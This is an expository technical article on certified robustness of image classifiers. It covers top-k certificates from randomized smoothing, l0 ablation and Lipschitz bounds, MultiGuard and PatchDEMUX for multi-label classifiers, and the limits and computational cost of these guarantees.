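Certified top-k accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images whose true label provably stays in the top k for every perturbation up to that size. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with noise of 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified 46.6% of ImageNet images for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. For about one image in six, they could guarantee that the true label stays in the top five but not that it stays first. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.2% for the top label and 67.2% for the top three.

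Certified accuracy for the top label alone has since exceeded that top-5 figure. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model removes most of the added noise before the image reaches the classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base network, so the same theorem applies. Because the denoiser makes mistakes, Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on noise chosen to make those mistakes as damaging as possible.

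| Certified top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising with fine-tuning, 2022 | 68% | 59% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The 2025 results come from 100 images, so the margin of error at a radius of 0.5 is about nine percentage points either way. The improvement since 2019 is much larger than that, though part of it comes from a stronger classifier.

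A label that provably stays first also stays in the top five, so certified top-5 accuracy for the 2025 system is at least 74% on those images and probably higher. A tester could compute the actual figure from the label counts for the noisy copies without running the network again, but the 2025 paper reports results only for the top label.

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is small. If a perturbation changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image equally, this radius allows each value to change by about a third of 1/255, while attackers are commonly allowed 8/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that converting $\ell_2$ guarantees in this way can give state-of-the-art certified results for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a poor conversion alone doesn't explain the gap.

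### Certificates without sampling

The same 2026 paper names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified $\ell_2$ robustness. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its outputs can change. If the list of logits can never move farther than the image does, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm. The true label then stays in the top k for every perturbation smaller than

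$$\frac{z_y - z_{[k]}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $z_{[k]}$ is the k-th highest logit among the other classes. This takes one run of the network and involves no chance of a sampling error. As with smoothing, considering the rivals jointly would improve the radius. If all k rivals trail by the same amount, it would be 29% larger for k = 5. The approach needs a network built or trained to keep its outputs from changing quickly, whereas the smoothing theorem applies to any network.

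### When the attacker can change only a few pixels

An attacker might completely change only a few pixels, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many changed. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certify lists against such changes with randomized ablation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and blanks out the rest instead of adding noise. In their ImageNet tests, they keep 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels, about 2%.

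The guarantee depends on how rarely the selection includes a changed pixel. If an attacker changes $r$ pixels of an image with $d$ pixels and each copy keeps $e$ of them, the share of copies with at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{e}\Big/\binom{d}{e}.$$

For five changed pixels on ImageNet, $\Delta$ is 9.6%. The other copies are the same as before the attack, so no label's probability can rise or fall by more than 0.096. The true label stays in the top k if

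$$p_l - \Delta > \min_{t=1,\dots,k} \frac{p_{S_t} + \Delta}{t}.$$

The structure is the same as for Gaussian noise, including the joint limits. With the same probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, the true label provably stays first if the attacker changes one pixel, and stays in the top two if the attacker changes up to eight. The full theorem also uses the finite number of ways to select the pixels, which means the probabilities can take only certain values. The bound is tight for k = 1, and for larger k nobody could improve it by more than one pixel without knowing more about the network.

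With five changed pixels, this method certified 69.2% of ImageNet images for the top three labels and 60.8% for the top label. Converting the earlier $\ell_2$ certificate gave only 9.0% for the top three, because changing five pixels from black to white is a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 3.9, far more than Gaussian smoothing can usually certify.

These certificates can't cover a sticker of any useful size. Even if the network gave the same label to every ablated copy, the top-3 guarantee would end at 68 changed pixels, fewer than the 81 in a nine-by-nine square.

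### How many true labels remain

For a multi-label classifier, a tester may want to know how many of the true labels survive. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, introduced what they describe as the first provable defence for such classifiers. For each noisy copy, the base classifier returns $k'$ labels. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels that appear in these short lists most often. If $L$ is the set of true labels and $g_k$ is the smoothed list, MultiGuard guarantees that

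$$|L \cap g_k(x+\delta)| \ge e \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le R.$$

MultiGuard guarantees that at least $e$ true labels remain in the list of $k$ predicted labels, whatever the attack. If fewer than $e$ remained, the list would contain at least $k-e+1$ false labels, each at least as frequent as the $e$-th most frequent true label. To find $e$, MultiGuard rules this out by showing that the $e$-th most frequent true label stays more frequent than the $(k-e+1)$-th most frequent false label.

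Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = k' = 3$, that the true labels "person" and "dog" appear in 95% and 70% of the short lists, and that the false labels "car", "chair" and "cat" appear in 60%, 40% and 35%. To keep both true labels, "dog" has to stay ahead of "chair", which holds up to a radius of 0.19. To keep at least one, "person" has to stay ahead of "cat", which holds up to a radius of 0.51.

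MultiGuard also considers labels jointly, both the true labels and the false ones they are compared with. Suppose that $k = k' = 1$ and that the classifier assigns "person" to 45% of the noisy copies, "dog" to another 45%, and a false label to the remaining 10%. If the two true labels are considered separately, each is guaranteed to stay ahead of the false one up to a radius of 0.29. Their combined share of 90% guarantees that at least one of them stays ahead up to a radius of 0.43.

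### What MultiGuard achieved

Jia and colleagues tested MultiGuard on 500 images each from VOC 2007, MS COCO and NUS-WIDE. They trained the base classifiers with added noise and used 1,000 noisy copies per image. For comparison, they applied the 2019 top-k certificate to each true label separately and counted how many passed. These are the VOC results at a radius of 0.5, with k = 3 and $k' = 1$:

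| Certified measure | Separate top-k certificates | MultiGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of returned labels that are true) | 24.3% | 31.3% |
| Recall (share of true labels returned) | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| F1 score | 33.0% | 42.6% |

MultiGuard's precision falls to 23.6% and its recall to 48.8% without the joint limits, so these limits account for the whole improvement. MultiGuard also did better than separate certificates on MS COCO and NUS-WIDE.

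A precision of 31.3% on VOC means that on average 0.94 of the three returned labels are guaranteed to be true. Comparing this with the recall suggests about 1.4 true labels per picture, close to the count by Hu and colleagues. (The MultiGuard paper gives 2.5 objects per picture, which probably counts two people as two objects.) Most VOC pictures have fewer than three true labels, and with an average of 1.4, even a perfect list of three would have a precision of only about 47%. The VOC result is therefore mostly evidence about keeping one true label in the list, and less about keeping several.

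Increasing the list length $k'$ improves results when there is no attack, but the guarantees weaken faster as the radius grows. Increasing the other list length, $k$, raises certified recall and makes the list more robust, but the list also includes more false labels.

### Later work on multi-label guarantees

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) applies multi-label smoothing to watermarks. *PatchDEMUX* defends multi-label classifiers against adversarial patches by treating each one as a series of yes-or-no classifiers, one per label, and applying an existing single-label patch defence to each. A true label counts as a guaranteed hit if it passes certification and as a miss if it fails, while an absent label that fails counts as a false alarm.

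This count is pessimistic because it assumes that one patch can break every uncertified label at once. If "dog" is vulnerable only to a patch on the left of the picture and "car" only to one on the right, a single patch can't remove both. A second version of the certificate uses where each label is vulnerable to give stronger guarantees. With the single-label defence PatchCleanser, certified average precision was 44.9% on MS COCO and 56.0% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 85.3% and 92.6% for the same defended classifiers without an attack.

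This design suits systems that use a threshold because each label has its own certificate. MultiGuard is for systems that return a fixed number of labels, and neither guarantee applies directly to the other kind of system.

### What the certificates leave open

None of these smoothing certificates covers the order of the list. Jia and colleagues left certified ranking to future work, but the formula for the top label gives a conservative guarantee, since the same argument works for any two labels. In the first example, the label at 0.35 is guaranteed to stay ahead of the one at 0.10 up to a radius of 0.22, but to stay behind the true label only up to 0.033. The order of the whole list is guaranteed up to the smallest radius for any neighbouring pair, including the last label on the list and the first one off it, and that radius will often be tiny.

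A top-k certificate also covers only the true label, so every other label in the list can change. MultiGuard guarantees that a minimum number of true labels remain, but not which ones. A filter that needs to catch "weapon" in a picture of a person holding one therefore needs a certificate for "weapon" itself, because "person" alone could satisfy a guarantee that at least one true label remains.

Attackers may instead want to add a particular false label, such as "weapon". MultiGuard's published results don't cover this case, but a tester can apply its theorem by letting $L$ contain every label except "weapon" and checking whether all k returned labels are guaranteed to come from $L$. In the five-label example, the same check shows that "cat" stays out of the top three up to a radius of 0.16.

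All of these guarantees apply only to the smoothed or otherwise defended classifier, so an operator who certifies a smoothed version and then deploys the ordinary network has no guarantee. The guarantees also cover only the stated kind of change, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of 0.5 does not cover a rotated picture or a printed sticker. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

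### What the certificates cost

More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, the ordinary top-1 accuracy of the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, show that certified accuracy also drops sharply when the base network was trained only on clean images, so in practice operators have to retrain it or put a denoiser in front of it.

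Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the probabilities and calibrating it once, so that certifying a new image no longer requires many runs of the original network.

The method of Lin, Mazumder and colleagues also avoids most of the sampling, and ran up to 494 times faster on small devices. It uses a linear approximation of the network's behaviour under noise and samples from a distribution based on that approximation. The confidence limit covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which could make a radius too large. For a security claim, a tester should check these radii against ordinary smoothing on at least some of the images.

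Returning an answer takes fewer copies than certifying one. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. An attacker can force the classifier to decline by making the vote close, even within the certified radius.

This problem is worse for lists, because the published procedure for top-k predictions declines to answer if any two neighbouring labels have similar counts, even when both are clearly in the list. With 1,000 copies and counts of 400, 350 and 100, it would return nothing for k = 2, because the first two counts are too close to rank. An operator who needs only the set of labels should instead test whether the labels in the list are ahead of those outside it.
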